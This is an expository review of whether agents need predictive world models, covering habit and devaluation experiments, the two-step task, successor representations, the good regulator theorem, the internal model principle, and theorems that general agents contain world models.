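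More recent work has not settled the matter. Molinero and colleagues found that contingency degradation does not detect the formation of habits in people either, but *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports inducing habits with a game that people played on their phones in daily life. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation, although the most engaged players, who had the most practice and rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. People seem to keep using what they know about the results of their actions through far more repetition than early experiments on rats would suggest.

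### The two-step task

Devaluation yields very little data, because an experimenter can spoil a food for a rat only once. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which almost every choice gives some information about whether the person is using a model.

The participant first chooses between two symbols, left and right. Left leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and to a green screen otherwise, and right does the reverse. Each screen offers two further options, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning them.

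The two kinds of learner respond differently when a choice has its unusual result. Suppose you choose left, land on green and win. A model-free learner credits the choice it made and becomes more likely to choose left again. A learner with a model of the task infers that green is good and that right usually leads there, so it becomes more likely to switch to right. If the win raises its estimate of the green screen by 0.5, the value of right rises by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the value of left by only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

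Seventeen people did 201 trials each, and as a group they showed both patterns. Fourteen tended to repeat a choice after a win, and in ten the effect of a win depended on whether the transition was usual or unusual, as it would if they were using a model. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Brain scans showed that a learning signal in one part of the striatum also reflected both strategies, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Many neuroscientists had thought this signal was purely model-free. The result counts against the idea of two separate systems, which the experiments on brain-damaged rats suggest.

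*Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a related experiment that is closer to Tolman and Honzik's. People learned where each choice led before the experimenters told them what the final outcomes were worth. They could then choose well right away only by using a model of where the choices led. They did so, but the model's influence declined quickly as they gained direct experience.

### Strategies that look like planning

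In the two-step task, planning earns no more reward than model-free learning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both kinds of learner and found that the planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%, against 50% for choosing at random. People may plan anyway because an experimenter has explained the task to them, but a rat would have little reason to. Akam's group therefore simulated a version that rewards planning more. Each screen has only one option, the usual transition happens 80% of the time, and one screen gives a reward 80% of the time while the other does so 20% of the time, with the two swapping every 50 trials. The planner was then rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

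But the clearer pattern also allows shortcuts. A learner could treat the end of one trial as a cue for the next and acquire four fixed rules:

- after a win on blue, choose left;
- after a win on green, choose right;
- after a loss on blue, choose right;
- after a loss on green, choose left.

Ordinary model-free learning can find these rules, because each one only links a stimulus to a response. Someone who follows them will choose left, land on green, win and then switch to right, as a planner would. An experimenter can still distinguish the two, because the rule-follower's choices depend only on the previous trial, while a planner's estimates build up over several.

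A more sophisticated learner is much harder to distinguish from a planner. It estimates which screen is better, updates the estimate after every win or loss, and has one fixed response for each possibility. In the simulations it won about as often as the planner, and its choices had the same telltale pattern over many trials. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting both strategies to the data, but they had sessions of 10,000 simulated trials. This learner has a state representation, namely its estimate of which screen is better, but it has no predictive world model because it doesn't represent where left or right will lead.

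People do something similar when they learn to take the ring road at rush hour and the direct route at other times. They may have worked this out once with a map, but now they only need to look at the clock.

Akam's group did not think that shortcuts explain most of the results from people, who usually do only about 200 trials and know how the task works before they start. They worried more about animals trained for thousands of trials, and about people who have practised so much that a second task no longer disrupts their apparent planning. Researchers face the same difficulty in testing whether apes read minds or only follow learned cues. One remedy is to occasionally swap which choice leads to which screen. Fixed rules then stop working, but a learner with a model can update it.

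### The successor representation

Between a stored value and a full model lies an intermediate case, which reinforcement learning researchers call the successor representation. For each action in each place, the agent stores how often it can expect to visit every other place afterwards, with later visits counting for less. It stores separately how rewarding each place is. To value an action, it multiplies the two and adds up the results:

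$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,R(s')$$

Here $M(s,a,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to place $s'$ after taking action $a$ in place $s$, and $R(s')$ is the reward there.

For example, an animal is in a hall with two exits, each leading through a room to a larder. The food in the left larder is worth 10 and the food in the right larder is worth 4. If each extra step reduces the weight of a visit by a tenth, the table entry for reaching either larder through its own exit is 0.9, so going left is worth 9 and going right 3.6. When the food in the left larder spoils, the animal changes only one reward, from 10 to 0. The value of going left falls to zero, and the animal passes the devaluation test by going right without first making a disappointing trip left.

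Suppose instead that the food is fine but builders have swapped the two inner doors, so that the red room leads to the poorer larder. Someone carries the animal to each room and lets it walk through the new door. A full model stores single steps, so back in the hall the animal could combine "left leads to the red room" with "the red room leads to the poorer larder" and go right. With a successor representation, it still goes left, because its table entry for the hall links going left with the richer larder. That entry changes only when the animal makes the trip from the hall again or replays it in memory. Russek and colleagues show that such replay can remove much of this weakness.

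The successor representation weakens the older evidence for full models. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) put simulated agents that use this representation in a copy of Tolman's maze. After 50 trials without reward, the agents learned the route to a newly placed reward faster than agents that had not explored. Exploration helped most when each exploratory trial had ended where the reward would later appear, as earlier experiments had found in rats. So an agent can show both latent learning and sensitivity to devaluation without knowing what each single step leads to.

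Detours and altered routes are more revealing, because they change where actions lead rather than what places are worth. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a way to compare the two kinds of change in people. Participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped, and choose between the two starting pictures. Either swap reverses which starting picture is the better choice, so someone using a full model should cope with both. But *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people in experiments by Momennejad and colleagues had difficulty when the transitions between pictures had changed. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, 2025)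 think there is now much evidence that people and animals use successor representations, though nobody yet knows how they acquire them.

A successor representation predicts what will follow from an action, but only as a total over future steps, and only if the agent keeps behaving as it has. It is best called a partial predictive world model. An agent that uses one may respond at once to a change in what it wants but be slow to notice a change in what its actions cause, so psychology's two tests can give different results.

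### Does "goal-directed" mean "model-based"?

A section of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning matches model-based learning with goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning with habits. After reading it, the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi asked in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* whether Rohin Shah and others in AI safety also meant model-based learning when they called an agent goal-directed.

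Shah agreed that model-based systems are typically goal-directed, because they search for actions that achieve high reward. But Shah thought that strong model-free systems usually are too, such as AlphaZero (chess and Go) with its look-ahead search switched off, OpenAI Five (Dota 2) and AlphaStar (StarCraft II). Shah also mentioned a program that gets out of simple mazes by always following the right-hand wall, which seems at least somewhat goal-directed even though it is hard to find a model in it. Shimi replied that a program which had *learned* this rule would presumably have got it from a model of mazes, but Shah had in mind one whose programmer wrote the rule in. Shah saw goal-directedness as a matter of degree, whereas some others expect a fairly sharp threshold because they believe that general intelligence requires something like search.

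Part of the disagreement arises because some people consider changes in the situation and others consider changes in the goal. AlphaStar can cope with battles it has never seen, so if we know that it is trying to win, we can predict a good deal about what it will do in a new one. If two players agree that whoever loses their whole army first is the winner, a human can immediately start playing badly on purpose. A purely model-free player would go on winning by the old rules until enough defeats by the new ones had changed its stored values. It can adapt to new situations without being able to adjust immediately to a new goal, and psychology's devaluation test measures only the ability to adjust to changed goals.

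On the psychologists' definition, the question of whether a goal-directed agent needs a model has an easy answer, but that answer doesn't cover the wall-following program or perhaps the game players, all of which reliably bring about particular outcomes. Anyone who wants to know what a system is likely to do to its surroundings has to consider these systems too. The broader definition of an agent covers even a thermostat, and it counts an overtrained rat that keeps pressing for food it will no longer eat as an agent pursuing food. On that definition, it remains open which agents need a model. The label "model-free" doesn't settle the question for AlphaStar, since it describes only how a system learned.

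## Whether every good regulator must be a model

Watt's governor and Beer's circle-catching agent both work without anything that looks like a predictive world model. A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, seems to rule out such cases. Conant and Ashby (1970) wrote in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that their result had changed model-making "from optional to compulsory" for anyone designing a regulator. They added that a brain, which keeps its owner alive by regulating its surroundings, must learn by forming models of them.

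Many researchers still accept that every good regulator must be a model. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) repeats that any system capable of adaptive control must have or embody a model of its environment. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) fully accepts the claim and objects only when people infer from it that a system with a model is conscious. A thermostat would also have a model in this sense, and nobody concludes that thermostats are conscious. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani found the theorem cited as a proof in psychology, in neuroscience and in a paper advising new robotics students.

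### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the theorem, the state of a system, $S$, and what a regulator does, $R$, together determine an outcome, $Z = f(R, S)$. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. $S$ covers the movements of the bird and the gun, $R$ covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and $Z$ is where the shot goes.

They count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, and they measure the variation by its entropy:

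$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. It grows with the number of possible outcomes and as their probabilities become more equal.

Suppose half of nights are cold and half are mild, and a heater has two settings. On a cold night, the high setting brings a room to 19 degrees and the low setting brings it to 15. On a mild night, the high setting brings it to 23 and the low setting to 19. A regulator that chooses high on cold nights and low on mild ones gets 19 degrees every time, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. If it chooses the setting by coin toss on cold nights, the room is at 19 degrees three-quarters of the time and at 15 the rest of the time, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits.

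The proof generalizes this by showing that with the best possible regulator, each state of the system leads to a single outcome. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with one action and sometimes with another, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. One of those outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always chose the action that leads to it, that outcome would become more common and the other rarer, which always lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not the best possible.

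The actions may still vary. If the house has two identical heaters and either is enough on a cold night, a regulator can toss a coin between them and still get 19 degrees every time. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. Without the coin, each state leads to a single action, and the action is a function of the state:

$$R = h(S)$$

The theorem is only that the simplest of the best regulators respond to the system deterministically. The function $h$ that describes this response is the "model" in the title.

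### Why the title claims too much

Conant and Ashby concede that "every" is too strong, since the regulator with the coin does just as well and is not a model in their sense. Thobani adds that this regulator may not be more complex in any practical way, because building a machine that responds with no randomness can take more work than building one that is a little noisy.

The loose definition of "model" is a bigger problem. In Thobani's example, a golfer putts on ground that slopes so that the ball goes into the hole whatever the putter's angle. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at some arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. A constant counts as a function of any variable, so this angle is a function of the hole's location, and the regulator passes as a model of that location. But someone who learned the angle would know nothing about where the hole is.

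At the opposite extreme, Wentworth notes in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that passes on the system's state unchanged also counts as a model, however complicated the system is, even though the regulator computes nothing. Wentworth thought the original paper might have the most misleading title and summary in mathematics. The mathematician John Baez had already struggled with it in 2016. In a passage quoted by a reader of Wentworth's post, Baez complained that the notation was nonstandard and the hypotheses unclear, and he resorted to guessing what the theorem was meant to be.

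The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state of the system. An ordinary thermostat senses only the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and not whether the night is cold or mild. Conant and Ashby called this kind of regulation error-controlled and thought it primitive, because something has to go wrong before the regulator can respond. They used a cow to show how it differs from regulation that responds to causes. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if a stream of ice-cold air is driven past the cow, its brain gets warmer without cooling first, because its skin has already detected the cause. The theorem is mainly about regulators that respond to causes, and Wentworth remarks that its content is trivial for feedback control.

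Low entropy is also a strange definition of success. The reader who quoted Baez also imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clear the rubbish and only sometimes succeeds produces varied outcomes, so it counts as worse than one that does nothing and leaves the streets equally filthy every day. Wentworth considers this a minor problem because we can choose $Z$ so that its entropy is lowest when the results are best. Even then, the theorem would still assume perfect knowledge and count the golfer's 63 degrees as a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

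### A memory that has to serve many purposes

Wentworth tried to find conditions under which a regulator really must contain a model. In this version, the regulator receives only evidence $X$ about the system and tries to maximize expected utility. The posterior is the probability of each state of the system given that evidence. If two pieces of evidence produce the same posterior, the same action is best for both. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it first computed the posterior and then discarded the evidence. But a regulator can behave this way without computing the posterior, just as a table of moves can play noughts and crosses without searching ahead.

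Wentworth's main idea was to make the regulator store information before it knows what it will need. It sees $X$, stores a summary $M$, receives further information $Y$ about which outcomes matter, and then acts.

Suppose a gardener studies the sky, a barometer and the forecast in the evening, then leaves a note for a colleague who will decide at midnight whether to heat the greenhouse. If the threshold for heating is always a 50% chance of frost, the gardener can just write whether to heat. But suppose the threshold changes from night to night with the plants and the price of fuel, and the gardener doesn't know whether it will be as low as 10% or as high as 90%. The gardener must then leave different notes for a 60% and a 70% chance of frost, because if the threshold turns out to be 65%, the colleague should heat only in the second case. The same is true of any two probabilities, so the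 note must convey the chance of frost itself.

If every extra word costs something, the note will also contain nothing more. Two evenings with the same chance of frost will get the same note, even if the clue was the barometer on one and the sky on the other. In symbols, for any two pieces of evidence $x$ and $x'$,

$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

so the stored summary is the posterior in some encoding. The result depends on four assumptions:

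- the regulator makes the best possible decisions;
- information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to carry some of it from one stage to the next;
- it stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions;
- for any two different posteriors, the later information can set at least one task in which the best action differs.

Without the requirement to store as little as possible, the memory may also contain irrelevant details, but it must still contain the posterior. The requirement to make the best possible decisions is more restrictive, because a colleague who accepts being right on nearly all nights can manage with notes that don't distinguish 60% from 61%.

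The requirement for a variety of tasks also applies to the jay with its buried acorn. The bird's memory has to contain more about where the food is if the bird may use that memory for several purposes. Even then, Wentworth's regulator must store only a state representation. The note gives the chance of frost but not the effect of the heater, which the colleague has to know already. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that the note may not be intelligible alone. If it is in code, one also has to know what the colleague would do on reading it, so the regulator as a whole, rather than the note alone, encodes the posterior.

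Readers quickly saw that the theorem might apply to neural networks. The training data would be the early evidence, the network's weights would be the memory, and each new input would set the later task. A network trained on a wide enough variety of problems would then have to store information about the world. Wentworth agreed with the outline but warned that applying the theorem to a particular network would require carefully matching the network's parts to the theorem's variables. Real networks also don't make perfect decisions or store the least information possible.

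### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, that does apply to regulators which sense only their own errors. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published it in 1976. Its usual slogan is "a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment". *The Internal Model Principle*, a blog post explaining the theorem, remarks that every word of this needs a footnote.

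A small example shows what the slogan means. Let $x$ be the distance of some quantity from its target, $d$ a disturbance that pushes it away and $u$ the controller's push. The quantity changes at the rate

$$x' = -x + d + u$$

Suppose the disturbance is constant, with $d = 5$. Without a controller, $x$ settles at 5. A proportional controller pushes back in proportion to the error. With $u = -9x$, the system comes to rest when $0 = -x + 5 - 9x$, which gives $x = 0.5$. A controller eleven times as strong, with $u = -99x$, reduces the error to 0.05. No proportional controller can eliminate the error, because it pushes only while there is an error. Watt's governor has the same weakness.

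An integrator instead keeps adjusting its push while any error remains, for instance by the rule $u' = -x$. It can come to rest only when $x = 0$, where the equation above becomes $0 = 5 + u$, so it settles at $u = -5$. If the disturbance falls to 3, the integrator moves to −3. It has no sensor for the disturbance, but anyone could work out the disturbance's exact strength from the integrator's state.

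The reason for this applies to other disturbances too. To hold $x$ at zero, the controller has to push with exactly $-d$ at every moment. But its only sensor measures $x$, which is now zero and so provides no information about $d$. The controller must therefore produce the right push without input. If $d$ is constant, it only has to hold a number. If $d$ rises and falls like a wave, an integrator always lags a little, so the controller needs a part that keeps oscillating at that frequency without input. An engineer can build in the frequency and let feedback set the wave's height and timing.

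None of this applies to a controller that can measure the disturbance directly, since it can counteract whatever it measures, or to one that may leave a small error, as most thermostats do. Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that the classical principle is also limited to linear systems, in which effects add up, as they do in the equation above. Engineers have extended it to many nonlinear systems, but only with further conditions on how those systems behave.

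Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examined a more abstract version of the principle that also covers nonlinear systems. It divides the world into an environment that produces disturbances, a "plant" that the controller has to keep on target, and the controller itself. The controller must eventually bring the plant to its target and keep it there, and from then on it must run by itself, without responding to the plant. They consider this last requirement a strong assumption. If there is noise and the target allows some margin for error, a controller has to keep reacting to hold the plant within that margin. Most heated rooms are like this, because people open doors and switch on ovens.

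These assumptions are enough to show that the controller's behaviour is a simplified copy of the whole system's behaviour. To conclude that the controller models the environment in particular, the standard version must also assume that each state of the environment allows only one state of everything else. Baltieri's group find this assumption hard to motivate. The integrator above satisfies it, because $d = 5$ always goes with $x = 0$ and $u = -5$. Two integrators that share the work violate it, because they might settle at −2 and −3, or at −1 and −4, depending on where they started. The pair would still regulate perfectly, and one could still find the disturbance by adding the two numbers.

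The internal model principle therefore comes closer than Conant and Ashby's theorem to justifying the word "model". An integrator's state represents the present disturbance, and an oscillator also carries information about what the disturbance will do next. But by assumption the controller cannot affect the environment. The principle therefore requires information about what will happen whatever the controller does, whereas a predictive world model represents what would follow from each action an agent could take.

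### A bicycle spring and a rock on a beach

Thobani argues that even this principle defines a model too loosely. He considers a recent version by Wonham, which requires that the controller's next state depend only on its present state and that each state of the environment correspond to a different state of the controller.

In Thobani's example, a bicycle with a suspension spring rides over bumpy ground. The environment is the height of the ground under the front wheel and the next change in height, the plant is the frame, and the controller is the spring. Regulation is perfect when the frame is level. Thobani stipulates that each change in height is half the one before, until a change is smaller than 0.1, after which the ground is flat. For example, a first change of 0.8 is followed by changes of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and then by level ground.

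The spring meets both criteria. Higher ground compresses it more, so each height gives a different length. The ground follows a fixed rule, so the spring's length does too. The ground eventually levels out, so regulation becomes perfect, and the principle's other assumptions also hold. Yet the spring only yields to whatever is under the wheel. It does not use its length to predict the ground, and a rider who removed it could not use it to find out what bumps lie ahead.

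One could reply that a model must not depend on constant influence from the thing it models. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach; if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. No later wave moves it. The rock also emits radiation regularly, so it contains a kind of clock. From the rock's position and clock together, one can tell the height of the current wave. On even ticks, for instance, a rock on the beach corresponds to a high wave and a rock on the seabed to a low one, while on odd ticks the reverse is true. If we sort the rock's states into two groups by the wave height they correspond to, the rock meets the criteria even though the waves no longer affect it.

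This example is less convincing than the spring. Someone who could read the clock and knew where the rock had landed could use it to predict the waves. But that person would be making the prediction, since nothing in the rock depends on how its states correspond to the waves. Thobani concludes that correspondences are easy to find. For a model to be genuine, an agent must be able to use its variables as predictions of something in the world, and these predictions must help explain why the agent succeeds. He also thinks that a model should be able to run at least partly without input from what it represents.

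The integrator does better than the spring by this standard. If its sensor fails and reads zero from then on, the integrator keeps pushing at −5, which cancels the disturbance as long as the disturbance stays the same. The controller succeeds because its state stands in for the disturbance. One could fairly call this a prediction, though a minimal one, that the disturbance will not change.

### Beliefs in the eye of an observer

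Virgo and colleagues instead asked when an observer can consistently describe a regulator as having beliefs. Their theorem drops the special assumptions of earlier theorems, such as perfect knowledge of the system, but it covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

The observer decides which combinations of agent and environment count as good. Regulation requires a regulating set, which is a collection of one or more good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

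Suppose a crude thermostat registers only whether a room is cold (18 degrees or below), warm (21 or above) or in between. It turns the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and otherwise leaves it alone. Every ten minutes the room gains a degree if the boiler is on and loses one if it is off. The goal is to keep the room between 18 and 21 degrees. If the room starts at 21 with the boiler on, it will reach 22 and the thermostat will have failed. But if the boiler starts on at 18, 19 or 20 degrees, or off at 19, 20 or 21, the room will stay in range indefinitely. These six combinations of temperature and boiler state form a regulating set.

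Virgo's group then read the agent's beliefs off this set. If $K$ is the regulating set, an agent in state $x$ believes that the environment is in one of the states

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in K \,\}$$

The thermostat therefore believes that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees when the boiler is on, and at 19, 20 or 21 when it is off.

For this to be more than a figure of speech, the beliefs have to change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the boiler was on and the room was at 18, 19 or 20 would expect it to be at 19, 20 or 21 ten minutes later. If the sensor then registered "warm", that person would conclude that the room was at 21. The thermostat would switch the boiler off and believe that the room was at 19, 20 or 21, which includes the right answer. If the sensor registered "in between", the person would conclude that the room was at 19 or 20, while the thermostat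 would still believe it was at 18, 19 or 20, which is vaguer but not wrong. Virgo and colleagues call an assignment of beliefs a consistent belief map if its updates can lose detail but never rule out something that might be true.

They prove that an agent regulates successfully if and only if an observer can assign it beliefs that pass the test and according to which its goal is always met. The proof is short because the two conditions are the same. The room and thermostat never leave the regulating set exactly when the next temperature is always one that the thermostat's next belief allows. The theorem does exclude some devices, such as a thermostat whose switch sticks so that the boiler never turns off. The room then gets hotter and hotter, so no regulating set exists and no such beliefs are available.

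The theorem does not exclude a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore a belief that can never change. An observer can say that the doorstop always believes the world is in one of the states from which the door will stay open. This belief may be very complicated, since it covers everything that could push the door, but the doorstop itself is simple. Virgo's group call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They contrast it with a detective who examines clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. To solve the case, the detective has to change internally in response to each discovery, so the beliefs that the theorem attributes to the detective reflect what he or she has learned. The thermostat is much more like the doorstop than the detective. It has two beliefs, which differ only in whether the room might be at 18 or at 21 degrees.

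The beliefs are about the state of the environment, and the observer supplies the rules by which the environment changes. In the example, the description of the room specifies that the boiler adds one degree every ten minutes, but nothing in the thermostat does. If someone installed a weaker boiler that added half a degree, the thermostat would regulate just as well, and the observer would attribute a different model of heating to it even though nothing in it had changed. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence, saying that an agent can be interpreted as modelling any environment it could successfully regulate, whether or not it is in that environment. The theorem is therefore a sound way to describe regulators, but it does little to show what they contain.

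Ruffini offers a version that does not depend on an observer's beliefs. He compares the lengths of the shortest computer programs that reproduce the record of a system's behaviour with the regulator on and with it off. If regulation shortens the program by $\Delta$ bits, and the regulator and the world share $M$ bits of information, the probability of that particular pairing of world and regulator is at most proportional to $2^{M-\Delta}$. If regulation shortens the program by 20 bits and only 5 bits are shared, this limit is about 33,000 times lower than if 20 were shared. The calculation assumes that simpler programs are more likely to begin with. It also counts any shared information, whatever its form, as a model, so even a strong result would establish only the least demanding grade of model.

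### What regulation requires

Successful regulation by itself requires very little inside the regulator. The golfer can hold the putter still, and the doorstop need only stay where it is. A regulator needs to contain more when it has to work without some of the relevant information. If it can sense only the error and must remove it completely, it has to reproduce the disturbance internally. If it must store information before it knows how that information will be used, it has to keep whatever any of its later tasks might require. But even these regulators need only represent how things are, or how things will change without the regulator's intervention.

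The good regulator theorem therefore does not prove that a brain or an AI system has a predictive world model. Either may well have one, but the evidence has to come from what the system can do or from examining its internals.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, traces the weakness of the 1970 theorem to the goals it covers. An agent whose goals depend only on its next action does not need an accurate world model, and a fixed response can be enough. Fixed responses fail once a goal requires several coordinated steps. Nayebi also notes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. A thermostat has one goal and always faces the same test. An agent that can follow thousands of different instructions, many with several steps, faces far more tests, and Richens and colleagues claim to have proved that this kind of agent must have a world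 model.

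## Whether generally capable agents must contain a world model

Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent does reasonably well at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who knows how it would respond to each goal can calculate roughly what every action leads to. The proof requires the agent to be competent but assumes nothing about how it works or how it learned.

The new theorem shows how to derive the model from the policy and the goals. Two older kinds of calculation relate the same three things: planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and a policy.

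### What the theorem assumes

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and these probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and can always see which state it is in.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with a sticky door. Each push has a 0.3 probability of opening the door, regardless of earlier pushes, and the door swings shut after it opens. The theorem concerns whether the robot's policy must contain this probability.

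The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals that the agent must achieve in sequence. "Go to the door and push it, have it open on that push, then get back to the door" has a depth of three. If a goal offers alternatives, its depth is the depth of its longest alternative.

Since no real agent is perfect, the theorem allows a failure rate, $\delta$. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with $\delta = 0.25$ must achieve it with a probability of at least 0.6. The agent must do this well at every goal up to some maximum depth $n$. If $p$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{p}$ is the estimate calculated from the agent's policy, then

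$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$, where the bound is widest, the error for a perfect agent at depth 51 is at most $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.10$. With $\delta = 0.5$, the limit rises only to 0.14. Greater depth can compensate for a much lower success rate. If an agent achieves just one hundredth of the best possible success rate at every depth up to 5,001, the probability can still be estimated from its policy to within 0.10.

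The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an outcome with probability 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 allows an error of up to about 0.006, six times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with limited depth, may need to know only the more common transitions.

### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the model. An examiner offers the robot two options. It can flash a green light and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most $k$ times, or it can flash a red light and then push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than $k$ times. In both cases the robot returns to the door between pushes. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, with one subgoal for the light and two for each push.

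The robot commits itself with its first action, before it has touched the door. It can always return to the door and has no deadline, so its chances depend only on the door. For $p = 0.3$, its chances are as follows.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings (green) | Chance of more than $k$ openings (red) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
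| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect robot flashes red when $k$ is 2 and green when $k$ is 3. An examiner who has never seen the door can conclude that $p$ lies between about 0.26 and 0.36, because for any other value the robot would switch colors at a different $k$. Dividing 3 by the 10 pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at $k = 30$, which puts $p$ between about 0.296 and 0.306.

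The estimate is less precise if the robot is imperfect. With $\delta = 0.5$, the robot may choose the worse alternative if that has at least half the chance of the better one. It could therefore switch to green at 2, 3 or 4, but it could not choose a chance of 0.15 over one of 0.85. The estimate then falls between 0.2 and 0.4.

The examiner recovers the whole transition function by repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state. The procedure is the same for every agent and environment of this kind, and its only input is the agent's policy. This makes the result stronger than the one from Virgo's group, whose observer had to supply the environment's rules. It also differs from older theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, which fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices. As Richens and colleagues point out, one may be able to fit beliefs even to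 an agent that acts at random, and those beliefs need not match the real environment.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem guarantees nothing about myopic agents, whose goals have a depth of one. This is not just a weakness of the proof, because Richens and colleagues also proved that even a perfect myopic agent's policy does not narrow down the probability of any transition.

Suppose the door has two buttons and the robot gets one press to open it. If it presses the left button, an observer can conclude only that the left button is at least as likely to work as the right one. Their chances of working might be 99% and 98%, or 2% and 1%. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effect. Any choice is then perfect, so the robot's choices are compatible with every probability of the door opening, from 0 to 1.

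A myopic agent therefore only needs to know which action is best in each state for each goal. It may still have a world model, but its success isn't evidence that it does. The thermostat fits this description, because its next action is always enough to move the room's temperature in the right direction.

The two theorems leave out many errands, such as "get to the loading bay eventually", which has a depth of one but can take hundreds of steps. An agent that is good only at such errands does not need a model either. The robot can get from anywhere to anywhere and has unlimited time, so it will eventually complete any such errand, or any sequence of them, by wandering at random. Long sequences alone therefore do not require a model. The goals in the proof do, because the robot must choose in advance between two sequences and cannot undo a wrong choice.

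### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents first acted at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps to learn about the environment. There were ten agents for each amount of experience. The examiner then asked each agent to choose between runs of successes and runs of failures, with goals of different depths, and used the answers to estimate the transition probabilities. The average errors included these:

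| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, no matter how much experience they had. Their worst failure rate was therefore 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked because they did well on average.

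These agents built explicit world models from their experience and used them to choose actions. The examiner could not see the models, so the experiment is a fair test of the extraction. But it does not test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one anyway.

The errors that remain at great depth probably come from the agents' own models. An agent that takes 10,000 random steps tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If an outcome happens a fifth of the time, an estimate of its frequency from 100 tries will be wrong by about 0.03 on average, almost exactly the error in the table. Deeper questions can show more precisely what an agent has learned, but they can't correct its mistakes.

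### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

The original theorem covers agents that always respond to the same situation and goal in the same way. Many trained systems instead choose actions at random, with some more probable than others. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided their failure rate is below 0.5.

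The limit is needed because an agent can choose at random. One of the examiner's two alternatives always comes true, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the lights succeeds half the time, whatever the door is like. Even the best agent can at most succeed every time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these goals never exceeds 0.5, although its choices contain no information about the door. Below that limit, an agent's choices do contain such information, but the guarantee is weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For $p = 0.5$, 25 tries and a failure rate of 0.25, the error can be up to about 0.22 instead of 0.12.

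Nayebi also allows random choices and requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals, as the agents in the experiment did. The argument treats each either-or goal as a bet. If one side has a 0.65 chance of winning and the other 0.35, an agent that achieves at least 95% of the best possible success rate can choose the wrong side at most about 11% of the time. An agent that does well on average must therefore usually choose the better side when the two differ clearly, and its choices reveal where the odds change.

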